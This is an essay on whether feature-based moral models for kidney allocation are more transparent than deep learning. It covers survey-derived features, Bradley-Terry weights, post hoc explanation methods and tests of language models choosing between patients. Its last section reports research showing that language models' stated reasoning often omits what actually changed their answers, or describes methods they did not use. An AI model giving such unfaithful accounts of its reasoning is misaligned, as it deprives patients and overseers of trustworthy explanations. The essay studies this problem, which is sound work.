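# Whether moral models built from named features avoid the opacity of deep learning when scarce resources are allocated

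## How a moral model is built from survey features, and why it is said to be transparent

A feature-based moral model is a statistical model that predicts moral judgments from a short list of features that people have named as relevant. A research group centred on Duke University has developed such models, mainly for the question of which of two patients should get a donor kidney. Here a feature is a described property of a patient, such as years on the waiting list. The model multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds the results to get a score. Members of the group argue that such a model can be used to explain to a patient why someone else got the kidney. They argue that this cannot be done with a deep learning model, which is a neural network with many layers that forms its own internal categories from data.

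Kidneys for transplant are scarce almost everywhere. In the United States, about 94,000 people are waiting for one at any time, and the number of kidneys from deceased donors fell in 2025 for the first time in more than a decade, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). The *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025), the official American statistics, records 28,142 kidney transplants in 2023, the most ever, yet 11.4% of adult candidates had been waiting five years or more. In the United Kingdom, 6,813 patients were on the kidney waiting list at the end of March 2026, up from 4,743 four years before, according to the national transplant service (NHSBT, 2026).

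Somebody therefore has to choose, often in poor conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken by a call at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to look at charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Hospital ethics committees have more time, but seldom enough to read every file, and their members may hold different values from the community that pays for the hospital. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a computer to predict what the surgeon, or the public, would judge if informed, rational and impartial.

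### Three ways of building morality into a computer

Following Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg distinguish three approaches to building morality into computers. In the top-down approach, a programmer starts from general principles, adds the facts of a case and has the computer derive a verdict. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the popular example, break down quickly. A robot that may neither injure a human nor let one come to harm has no permitted action when it can stop an attacker only by hurting him. Consequentialism, the view that we should do whatever has the best results for everyone in the long run, requires information that no computer has. Absolute rules such as a ban on lying are easier to program, but most people reject some of their verdicts. Lists of duties that can override one another, such as Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's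 four principles of medical ethics, are more plausible but vaguer, and the computer would still need a way to settle conflicts between duties. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the biggest problem is that someone has to choose the principles, and moral theorists disagree about which to choose.

The bottom-up approach derives a pattern from cases. The authors imagine perhaps 1,000 participants, who would each describe perhaps 100 moral problems in their own words, mark which option is wrong, and then judge about as many problems written by others. Researchers would train a deep learning model on 90% of the scenarios, test it on the remaining 10%, then revise it and test it again on a fresh set. The authors call the method "unsupervised" because nobody would tell the model which words or categories matter. This is an unusual use of the word, since the model learns from the participants'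 verdicts.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg see two problems with deep learning. The first is that any word might help the prediction, even "a" as against "the", so the model needs a vast amount of data. The second is opacity, which means that some person cannot learn why a system gave its output. The term covers several different things, which need separating. A trained network might predict which acts people will call wrong without showing why people call them wrong, much less why they are wrong. Where lives are at stake, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write, people "deserve to know why the AI decided against them." They acknowledge attempts to make such networks partly interpretable, but reply only that the success of those attempts is in question. Both critics they cite wrote in 2009, before the most recent of those attempts.

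Their own proposal is a hybrid. Like the top-down approach, it starts with morally relevant categories, and like the bottom-up approach, it uses machine learning to find out how those categories combine. They concede that "supervised bottom-up" might be the more accurate name. The categories come from surveys. Sinnott-Armstrong said in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded part of the work, that the team is not trying to build its favourite moral theory into a machine.

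The method draws on the ideal observer tradition in moral philosophy. Roughly, its adherents hold that we are justified in believing an act is wrong if and only if an informed, rational and impartial observer would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the observer's disapproval as evidence that an act is wrong, but do not claim that the disapproval makes it wrong.

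### The hybrid method, step by step

Researchers first use an open-ended survey to ask people which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney and which should not. They use the second set of answers to decide which features to keep out of the model, so that it does not learn biases that people themselves recognise. The team planned to put both questions to the general public, doctors and hospital administrators. The researchers say that a survey can find out what people think ought to matter, but cannot establish what really ought to matter.

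The raw answers need editing because participants are vague, describe one feature in several ways, and, with only a few minutes to answer, forget things they would have mentioned on reflection. The researchers merge duplicates, sharpen the wording and add features that ethicists have proposed. Editing lets in the researchers' own assumptions, so they show the revised list to new participants, who can accept, add or strike out features. They may repeat this several times. They end up with separate lists of relevant, irrelevant and disputed features.

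Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report preliminary results for kidneys:

| What participants thought | Features |
|---|---|
| Almost all: should count | Urgency of need, time on the waiting list, likelihood of transplant success, age, current health, life expectancy, quality of life after the transplant |
| Most: should count | Smoking, drug abuse and alcohol abuse, both before and after diagnosis |
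| Vast majority: should not count | Race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth, reliance on government assistance |
| Disputed | Mental health, record of violent or non-violent crime, number of child or elderly dependents |

The article gives no percentages or sample size for these results. It credits them to a survey by Doyle and colleagues that was "in progress" in 2021 and that the team does not appear to have published since. The results therefore carry less weight than those of a finished study would.

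Published surveys on related questions give similar results for most features. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, used the same procedure for ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked 525 UK residents to name features that a doctor should consider and features that it would be wrong to consider. Of these respondents, 81% named age as relevant, 73% general health and 72% prospect of recovery, while 56% named race as a feature to ignore and 45% named gender. Dependents were a feature that 36% wanted considered and 7% wanted ignored. Chan and colleagues then showed 30 of the features to another 505 people and asked whether each should count for a patient, against, or neither. Pregnancy, a risk of dying soon and a long wait counted most strongly for a patient, and past violent crime was among the features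 that counted most strongly against.

Whether crime and dependents should count looks unsettled in other studies too. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* surveyed 172 people about liver allocation and found that most thought past crime should be irrelevant, though most would give priority to patients who had drunk less. *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation* reports that British kidney patients rated dependents among the least important factors but repeatedly raised them in interviews.

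A feature on the list may also stand for another one. In Chan and colleagues' study, 64% of the explanations for counting age appealed to medical considerations such as life expectancy, recovery or quality of life. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask whether age, current health and exercise habits are just proxies for life expectancy when kidneys are allocated. They suggest experiments that vary life expectancy independently of the other features, but admit that no feasible set of experiments could answer every such question.

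Once the researchers have a list of features, they need to know how much each one counts. People seem to be better at naming relevant features than at reporting how heavily those features should weigh in a conflict, so the team gives them conflicts to decide instead of asking for the weights directly. In each pairwise comparison, the respondent reads descriptions of two patients and chooses which should get the kidney. One feature might favour patient A while two others favour patient B, and the size of each difference can vary. The team's website also let people flip a coin instead of choosing, which showed that they saw no significant difference between the two patients.

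The number of possible conflicts between patients grows quickly as features are added. Three features with two values each make 8 different patients and 28 pairs, while ten such features make 1,024 patients and more than half a million pairs. Researchers therefore have to work with a few features at a time and pick the comparisons likely to yield the most information.

The researchers then fit a model to some of each person's choices and test it on the rest. If the model predicts well, it shows which features influenced the person's choices and how those features interacted. The researchers can compare this with what the person had said should matter. Individual models can be combined into a group model in several ways, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not commit to one.

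The last step is a set of corrections meant to bring the model closer to an ideal observer. To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers can give participants different amounts of information and see whether their judgments shift. To measure the effect of confusion, they can describe patients by three, six or nine features. To reduce bias, they can withhold features such as race and religion from both participants and the model, although the authors grant that a permitted feature such as a postcode can let the bias back in. The authors had not tried all of these corrections when they wrote. They call the whole procedure "artificial improved democracy" and intend it for advisory use. For example, a surgeon at 3 a.m. could consult a model trained on her own earlier choices in hundreds of conflicts, and if its answer differed from hers, she would have a reason to reconsider.

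### The earlier work on kidney exchange

The method grew out of an undergraduate thesis at Duke, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), which became a journal article, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Suppose a husband cannot donate to his wife, nor a sister to her brother, but the husband's kidney suits the brother and the sister's suits the wife. The two pairs can then trade. With many pairs, the problem is too complex to solve by hand, so an algorithm searches for the set of trades that gives the most patients a kidney. Often several sets would help the same number of patients, and Freedman and her co-authors asked whether public judgments could break the tie.

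The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four features that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet or drug use, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health apart from the kidney disease had 44 and 9. Dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5. The researchers kept the top three. They acknowledge that age had an advantage because the instructions used it as an example.

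Each feature then got two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old; before diagnosis they had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day; and they had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, 8,092 choices in total. Freedman lists how often participants chose each profile when it appeared, and the score that she estimated for it:

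| Age | Drinks | Other health | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | healthy | 23.7% | 0.011 |
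| 70 | 5 a day | cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model. If profile i has score p_i and profile j has score p_j, the probability that a participant picks i over j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Only the ratios between scores matter, so one profile's score can be fixed at 1. The top two profiles have scores of 1 and 0.236, so the probability that a participant picks the first over the second is 1 / 1.236, or about 81%.

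Freedman and colleagues used these scores only to choose between equally large sets of trades, because their participants had never said whether to save two patients of one kind or three of another. In 20 simulated runs of five years each, the old and new algorithms both matched about 61.7% of pairs. The new one matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as those with the worst. Most of the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, and other pairs did about as well as before. The matches hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, so the tie-breaking depended almost entirely on the order of the profiles rather than the size of the scores.

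Nobody on the team proposed using these numbers on real patients. John Dickerson, a co-author, said in The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?* that he did not think anyone on the team was advocating "fully crowdsourcing the organ allocation process". Freedman notes in the thesis that almost half of the participants were between 26 and 35 and almost three-quarters were white.

The 2020 article outlines the case for transparency. Its authors argue that unless we know what makes an act wrong, we cannot give comprehensible justifications for controversial decisions or check whether the system is working properly. They think this is difficult or impossible with uninterpretable machine learning, whereas features that people have named offer "an interpretable basis for the algorithm's predictions". They also call the priority weights that expert committees set for real exchanges often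 opaque and ad hoc.

Freedman (2020) criticized her own earlier method in a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*. Its single set of scores always ranks a healthy light drinker of 30 above a healthy heavy drinker of 30, although some participants chose the heavy drinker. She instead estimated a distribution of weights across the population and had the algorithm draw a new set from it whenever a patient-donor pair joined the exchange. This reflects disagreement better but makes decisions harder to explain, because a patient who asked why she lost out might have to be told that the weights came from a random draw.

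Researchers still use this approach. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) draws on a study in which participants judged 60 kidney allocation scenarios a day for ten days, with patients described by dependents, decades of life gained, drinks per day and crimes committed. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty people to learn whether simple models of this kind capture how people decide. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies the approach to heart transplants.

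### The score, and two invented patients

A score for each whole profile says nothing directly about single features. To get at those, the modeller replaces each Bradley-Terry score p with e^u, where u is the sum of the patient's features, each multiplied by its weight. The probability of choosing A over B then depends only on the difference between the two sums:

s = Σ weight × (A's value − B's value), summed over all features

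P(A is chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

When s is zero, the two patients are tied and the probability is one half. As s grows, the probability approaches 1. Freedman's follow-up uses this form with weights for three two-valued features. An older experiment on kidney priorities, *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, uses weights per unit, such as a weight for each year of waiting and another for each additional dependent.

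In an invented example, a moral model has four features. One of them, life years gained, is a statistical model's estimate of how many more years a patient would live with a transplant.

| Feature | Weight | A | B | A minus B | Contribution to s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 1.0 per decade | 20 | 10 | +1 decade | +1.0 |
| Years waited | 0.2 per year | 2 | 6 | −4 | −0.8 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day | −0.3 per drink | 0 | 2 | −2 | +0.6 |
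| Dependents | 0.4 per dependent | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | | | **+0.4** |

With s = 0.4, P(A is chosen) is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60. This is a prediction about whoever supplied the choices. If that was one surgeon, the model predicts that she would pick A in about six out of ten cases like this one. To turn the prediction into a decision, someone has to add a rule, such as giving the kidney to the patient with the higher probability.

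The weights also determine how much of one feature offsets another. A decade of life gained counts as much as five years of waiting, a dependent counts as much as two years, and each daily drink cancels a year and a half. Two more years on the list would have brought B level with A. If B did not drink, s would fall to −0.2 and B would get the kidney.

Under such a rule, the hospital could give B this explanation:

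> The kidney went to another patient. We compared the two of you on four features. Doctors expect the other patient to gain about ten more years of life from a transplant than you would, which counted 1.0 in that patient's favour. You have two alcoholic drinks a day and the other patient has none, which counted a further 0.6. You have waited four years longer, which counted 0.8 in your favour, and you have a dependent, which counted 0.4. The other patient scored 0.4 higher. Two more years of waiting would have made your scores equal, and if you did not drink, the kidney would have gone to you.

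B may well dispute this, perhaps because she thinks that drinking should not count or that the forecast of her life years is wrong. But she can see what there is to dispute, and the hospital took every number in the letter directly from the model.

The sum counts a feature the same whatever the others are, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think is wrong. They mock the idea of subtracting four kilograms of fault from five kilograms of dependents. Having several children may be a reason to give a parent the kidney, they say, but no reason if the parent has a conviction for child abuse. A short wait may count less against someone whose need is just as urgent but who was diagnosed late because others had better doctors. A modeller can add terms for such interactions, each with its own weight, but the letter to B would then be longer and harder to follow.

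### The argument for transparency

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make their case for transparency in two passages, one on the faults of the bottom-up approach and one on the merits of the hybrid. The numbered argument below combines them.

1. People whose lives are at stake deserve to know why a decision went against them.
2. A system that does not use human categories cannot tell them.
3. A feature-based moral model uses human categories and shows the weight of each.
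4. Those features correspond to reasons for the judgment.
5. So a feature-based moral model can give people the explanation they deserve.

The authors state the second premise without qualification but hedge most of the others. They write that people "often" deserve to know the reasons behind moral decisions that affect their lives, that supervision by human categories makes the results "more interpretable", and that the AI will "hopefully" be able to spell out a model of a person's judgments. On the fourth premise, they write that the features correspond to reasons "at least sometimes". For example, a patient's old age can be a reason to give the kidney to someone younger. They conclude only that, if the features that predict a judgment match the person's reasons for endorsing it, the AI can reveal why that person makes it.

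The reasons in that conditional belong to the person whose judgments the model predicts. When the surgeon follows a model of her own judgments, those reasons may also be why B did not get the kidney. If a hospital follows a model of the public's judgments, B learns at best why the survey respondents judged as they did, and the hospital still has to explain why it followed them.

The words "at least sometimes" also limit the fifth step. It supports only the claim that a feature-based model gives some patients the reasons they deserve, because the features match the reasons only in some cases. B's letter would be the same whether or not they matched in hers, so she could not tell from its four numbers whether she had been given those reasons.

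## What opacity is, and how much of it deep learning has

Two premises of the argument for transparency are about machines. One is that a system without human categories cannot give people the reasons they were denied a resource. The other is that a feature-based moral model uses such categories and shows their weights. Several things can keep a patient from learning why she was denied, and whether the premises are true depends on which of these is the obstacle.

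### Four obstacles

Jenna Burrell described three kinds of opacity in machine learning in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company or government may keep its system secret. It may disclose the code, but most people cannot read code. Or the system may be so complex that even an expert with all the code cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, extended Burrell's list and pointed out that secrecy and lack of expertise are not unique to machine learning. A committee of surgeons can also refuse to publish its criteria. They think machine learning is set apart by its complexity, which they call inscrutability, and by its nonintuitiveness. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too numerous and entangled for anyone to follow, and nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but can't make sense of them.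 They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast, a rule that is easy to state even though nobody can say why it works.

A short list of named features deals with some of these obstacles better than others:

| Obstacle | How it could affect patient B | Effect of a short list of named features |
|---|---|---|
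| Secrecy | The hospital will not reveal the weights | None |
| Lack of technical skill | The hospital publishes only its code | Large: the whole model fits in a letter |
| Inscrutability | Thousands of rules interact | Large, if the model is also a simple sum |
| Nonintuitiveness | The score depends on breakfast fruit | Keeps out odd features, but not odd weights |

The hospital in the invented example sent B the weights, but it could have kept them secret. According to Selbst and Barocas, organisations withhold such details to protect trade secrets or to stop people from manipulating their scores. A patient who knows that each daily drink counts 0.3 against her has a reason to understate her drinking to her doctor. She also has a reason to drink less, which Selbst and Barocas would probably not count as manipulation.

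Once B has the weights, she can follow the model easily. Selbst and Barocas take their minimum standard of understanding from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who asks whether a person can work through a model in her head and arrive at its output. They name four mathematical properties that make this easier. In a linear model, equal changes in an input produce equal changes in the output, as each year of waiting changes B's score by 0.2. In a monotonic model, more of an input pushes the output in only one direction. In a continuous model, a small change in an input never makes the output jump. A low-dimensional model has few inputs. B's score has all four properties, and she could recompute it by hand. The hospital's decision does jump, because the kidney passes from A to B when the difference between their scores crosses zero, but B can see exactly where that happens.

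A more realistic model would be harder to follow. In the preliminary survey that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report, most participants accepted thirteen features, if smoking, drug abuse and alcohol abuse count separately before and after diagnosis. Thirteen features make 78 pairs, and each pair could need its own interaction term. Most patients could not follow a model with thirteen weights and 78 interaction terms, even though every term used human categories.

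Named features also help with nonintuitiveness. Selbst and Barocas note that developers can restrict a model to features with an obvious bearing on the outcome. A survey of relevant features does roughly that, and would exclude something like breakfast fruit. But the weights come from data, so they can still be nonintuitive. If a fitted model gave each dependent a weight of −0.4, the hospital would have to tell B that her dependent had counted against her. She could follow the arithmetic without understanding why anyone would decide that way. Selbst and Barocas argue that to learn why a rule is what it is, people need to know how the developers built the model as well as what is in it.

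### Forecasts inside the score

B knows how long she has waited, how much she drinks and who depends on her, but nobody knows how many years she would gain from a transplant. A statistical model uses her medical data to forecast how long she would live with a new kidney and how long she would live without one, and the difference is her estimated gain. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg warn against treating such figures as exact, writing that it is unrealistic to claim that someone's life expectancy is precisely 42 years. B has one probability of dying within ten years, another of dying in the following ten, and so on, and nobody knows these probabilities precisely either.

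This number can change the decision. If the medical model had predicted 14 years for B instead of 10, life years would have counted 0.6 in A's favour instead of 1.0, and the two patients would have tied. But B cannot tell from the hospital's letter how the model arrived at 10.

If the medical model is a short formula, the hospital can send her that too. But it might be a deep network. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes one that Stanford University researchers trained on electronic health records to predict whether patients would die within three to twelve months. A hospital could feed such a network's output into a moral score with four features. The moral part would be as readable as before, but one of its inputs would be opaque.

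An opaque forecast can also make a readable letter wrong. The hospital told B that two more years of waiting would have made the scores equal. Suppose the medical model subtracts half a year of expected gain for every year that a patient has waited. Two more years of waiting would then count 0.4 in B's favour, but they would also lower her expected gain by a year, which counts 0.1 against her, and A would still get the kidney. Drinking could count twice in the same way, once openly at 0.3 per drink and again inside the forecast. The weights in the letter would be correct, but only for a change in one feature while the forecast stays the same, and in a real patient the forecast might change too.

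The problem extends beyond life years gained. Of the seven features that almost all participants in the preliminary survey accepted, at least three are forecasts: the likelihood of transplant success, life expectancy, and quality of life after the transplant.

### Named features and weighted sums are separate choices

The model that scored A and B differs in two ways from the deep network that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg criticise. Its inputs are named features instead of raw text, and it adds them up instead of passing them through a network. A modeller can change either without changing the other:

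| | Weighted sum | Network |
|---|---|---|
| **Named features** | The model that scored A and B | A small network that takes in age, drinks per day and number of dependents |
| **Raw text** | A model that gives every word in a patient's file a weight and adds them up | A deep network that reads the whole file |

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on judgments from 132 people, who each compared 40 pairs of patients described by named features (age, drinking and dependents). Such a network uses only human categories, but it has no single weight for dependents that a hospital could quote to B. The effect of a dependent may vary with B's age and drinking, and the network stores that effect in many numbers that have no meaning individually.

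Still, a hospital could learn a lot about this network by running it. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used four ages, three levels of drinking and three numbers of dependents. Those values make 36 possible patients and 630 pairs, so a hospital could run the network on every pair and print the results in a table. With many more features, the table would be too long to be useful.

Even then, the hospital could enter B's details again with her drinks set to zero and see whether the kidney now went to her. If it did, the hospital could truthfully tell her that she would have received the kidney if she did not drink. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite as offering a limited kind of interpretability. It is limited because B would not learn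 how much each feature had counted, but she would learn something true about why she lost, in human categories, even though nobody had interpreted the network's inner workings.

The model that adds up words has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because anyone can look up its weights but many of them will make no sense. B might learn that the word "currently" in her file had counted 0.2 against her, but that rule would not give her a reason for the decision.

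By "unsupervised deep learning", Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg mean the deep network that reads whole files. The label is unusual, but their argument depends only on the fact that nobody tells the network which categories to use.

Even that point supports less than they claim. The participants describe moral problems in their own words, which include many human categories, such as children, drinking and illness. The network can use these categories, but it can also use anything else in the text. So the premise that a system without human categories cannot give people reasons may be true, but it does not describe every deep network. The premise about feature-based models combines two claims, that a model uses human categories and that it shows a weight for each. The small network does the first without the second. B's letter was possible because her model had named features and was also a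 simple sum.

### Explanations made afterwards

Programmers have tried to get something like B's letter out of systems that are not simple sums. They leave the system as it is and use a second method to produce a post hoc explanation of its output. LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known methods.

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Applied to a network that scores patients, it works as follows:

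1. Take the patient whose score needs explaining.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of her description, for example with one drink fewer or a year more on the waiting list, and run each copy through the network.
3. Fit a weighted sum that matches the network's outputs for these copies as closely as possible, giving most influence to the copies most like the original.
4. Present the weights of that sum as the explanation.

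Babic, Cohen and Savulescu explain the weakness of this method by comparing it to a straight line that closely follows a curve near one point but cannot follow it everywhere. Two people scored by the same network can therefore receive different weights for the same feature. Suppose a network subtracts 0.3 from a patient's score for each of the first three daily drinks and nothing for any further ones. For B, who has two drinks a day, LIME would give a weight of around −0.3 per drink. For a patient who has six, it would give a weight of about zero, because one drink more or less would not change his score. If the hospital told him that drinking had not counted, it would mislead him, since drinking had lowered his score by 0.9.

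SHAP adapts a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants according to what each contributed. SHAP treats the features as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds. It starts from a baseline, such as an average patient, and changes the features to the real patient's values one at a time, measuring how far each change moves the output. A feature's effect can depend on which features have already been changed, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. Ten features can be ordered in more than three million ways, so in practice programmers estimate the average.

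Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's example of the parent convicted of child abuse shows what the averaging does. Suppose a network gives these scores:

| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| No children, no conviction | 0 |
| Children, no conviction | +0.4 |
| Conviction, no children | −0.3 |
| Children and conviction | −0.3 |

The network gives credit for children only to patients without a conviction. For a patient with both children and a conviction, SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be added. If the children come first, they add 0.4, and the conviction then subtracts 0.7. If the conviction comes first, it subtracts 0.3, and the children then add nothing. The averages, +0.2 for the children and −0.5 for the conviction, add up to the correct score of −0.3. But a hospital that reported them would tell the patient that her children had counted 0.2 in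 her favour when, given her conviction, they had made no difference.

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) object to post hoc explanations in general. They argue that such explanations are not unique, because different simple models can account for the same output, and that they do not reliably tell people what to do differently. They also argue that these explanations need not contain the factors that led to the decision, because a second method produces them afterwards. They call them "insincere-by-design" and compare them to fool's gold. In the later article with Savulescu, they describe LIME's output as a rationalisation of the decision. They argue that people who ask for an explanation want the motivating reasons, meaning those that in fact produced the decision, and that a surrogate model can at best supply some that would have supported it.

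The cases of the six-drink patient and the convicted parent support this, but the objection depends on the form of the model. In a weighted sum, adding a feature changes the total by the same amount whatever order the features are added in, so SHAP has no differing amounts to average. If SHAP took patient A as the baseline for B's score, it would return exactly the numbers in her letter. The objection also doesn't apply if the hospital reruns its network with B's drinks set to zero, because the hospital then reports what the network itself does, without using a simpler model.

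Babic and Cohen recommend interpretable models instead, usually simple sums or short decision trees, although they accept that these are sometimes less accurate. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu add that such models are hard to build for text or images. Interpretable models work much better with a short list of facts about patients, which favours Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method.

The same objection can also count against that method, because a feature-based moral model is a simple model that researchers fit to the judgments of a surgeon whose thinking they cannot inspect. If kidneys are allocated by the model's score, the weights show how the hospital reached its decision. If the surgeon decides for herself and the hospital then uses a model of her past choices to explain the result to B, the letter would show the same arithmetic, but it would be a post hoc explanation of her decision,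 with all the faults that Babic and Cohen describe.

### Language models that choose between patients

Among deep networks, hospitals are now most likely to consult large language models, which learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. Dickerson and colleagues tested nine of these models on kidney allocation and compared their choices with those of people who had taken part in earlier studies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two of DeepSeek, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Developers have since released more capable models, so the results describe only these nine.

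In one experiment, the models chose between patients in 14 pairs. Nine pairs differed only in age, only in drinking or only in dependents, and the other five set one feature against another. Each model completed the series 60 times. Like most people, the models almost always chose the younger patient and the lighter drinker when nothing else differed. They agreed much less about dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer. That pattern is nonintuitive but not inscrutable, because it is hard to make sense of but easy to describe.

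The models' answers also varied far less than people's. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority choice for that pair. Dickerson and colleagues list figures for eight models, which went against their usual answer between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. A hospital that consulted one of these models would get nearly the same answer every time, even where many people would have chosen differently.

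Another experiment reused the eight patient profiles from the kidney exchange study by Freedman and colleagues. Each model judged all 28 pairs 30 times. All the models agreed with people about which two profiles should come first and which two last. For the profiles in between, people had weighed age more heavily than drinking, but had not given it absolute priority. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

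These results are evidence that people can know why a deep network chose as it did. The researchers didn't examine the DeepSeek models' internal workings, but after 28 comparisons they could state the models' rule in one sentence, and it was simpler than the human rule. A patient who lost to a younger one could learn that her age was the reason.

Such a rule may not hold outside the test. In the main version of the experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put light drinking above youth. When the researchers presented each pair separately, without the earlier questions and answers, both models put youth first. In B's model, a year's waiting would have the same weight regardless of which patients the hospital had scored before her. The language models received the same named features as the human participants, but nothing confined them to those features, and the surrounding text also affected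 their choices.

Dickerson and colleagues also used pairs of patients that earlier researchers had designed to divide people. When one patient was better in every respect, more than 90% of people usually agreed, and so did the models. When the features conflicted, most models often disagreed with the majority of people. They gave more weight than people did to expected years gained and to the hours a patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. In many models, nothing outweighed a record of serious crime.

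When the researchers added the option to flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, people used it across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. A surgeon who was torn between two patients can tell B that the decision was close. A model that almost never flips a coin gives B no sign of a close decision, whereas the weighted sum's probability of 0.60 for A shows that the decision was fairly close.

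Further training made the models' answers more like people's, but it didn't make it any easier to see how the models reached them. The researchers trained four smaller, openly published language models on 30 choices from each of the 132 people, 3,960 in all, and tested them on ten further choices from each person. The best of the four, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, went from predicting 58% of the choices to predicting 77%, about as many as a decision tree, a chart of simple questions, trained on the same choices. When flipping a coin was also a possible answer, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. All four models now flipped coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped a coin.

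### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Dickerson and colleagues asked the models only for choices, but a language model can readily write reasons too. Many newer models also write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. If that passage accurately reported how the network reached its choice, deep learning could give patients the explanation that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say it cannot.

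Such a report might leave out what changed the model's choice. When Dickerson and colleagues described patient B before patient A, seven of the nine models changed their choice in at least one of the 14 pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed it in about a third of them. The changes occurred where the patients had different numbers of dependents. A model asked to justify either choice could write a sensible paragraph about dependents, and a reader could not tell from it that the order had made the difference.

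In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly, using multiple-choice questions unrelated to patients. They gave models the questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, it did 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, so a reader of the reasoning would usually not have learned what changed the answer.

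Results are better when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini showed such a pattern in 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it wrote out its reasoning first, did so in only 0.04%. But this kind of test detects only contradictions, so a model that always favoured the patient with the longer description would pass if the descriptions stayed the same when the question was reversed.

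The alternative is to look inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced which internal patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to particular outputs. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of patterns estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the model was asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. This did not match the method the researchers had traced. Their technique gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts were simplified.

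Researchers have recovered part of how deep networks produced some outputs, so it is too strong to claim that a deep network cannot, even in principle, provide its reasons. For B's purposes, the claim is still close to the truth. If a hospital gave her a language model's explanation of the model's choice, it could not assure her that the explanation was accurate, and it could not yet routinely check.

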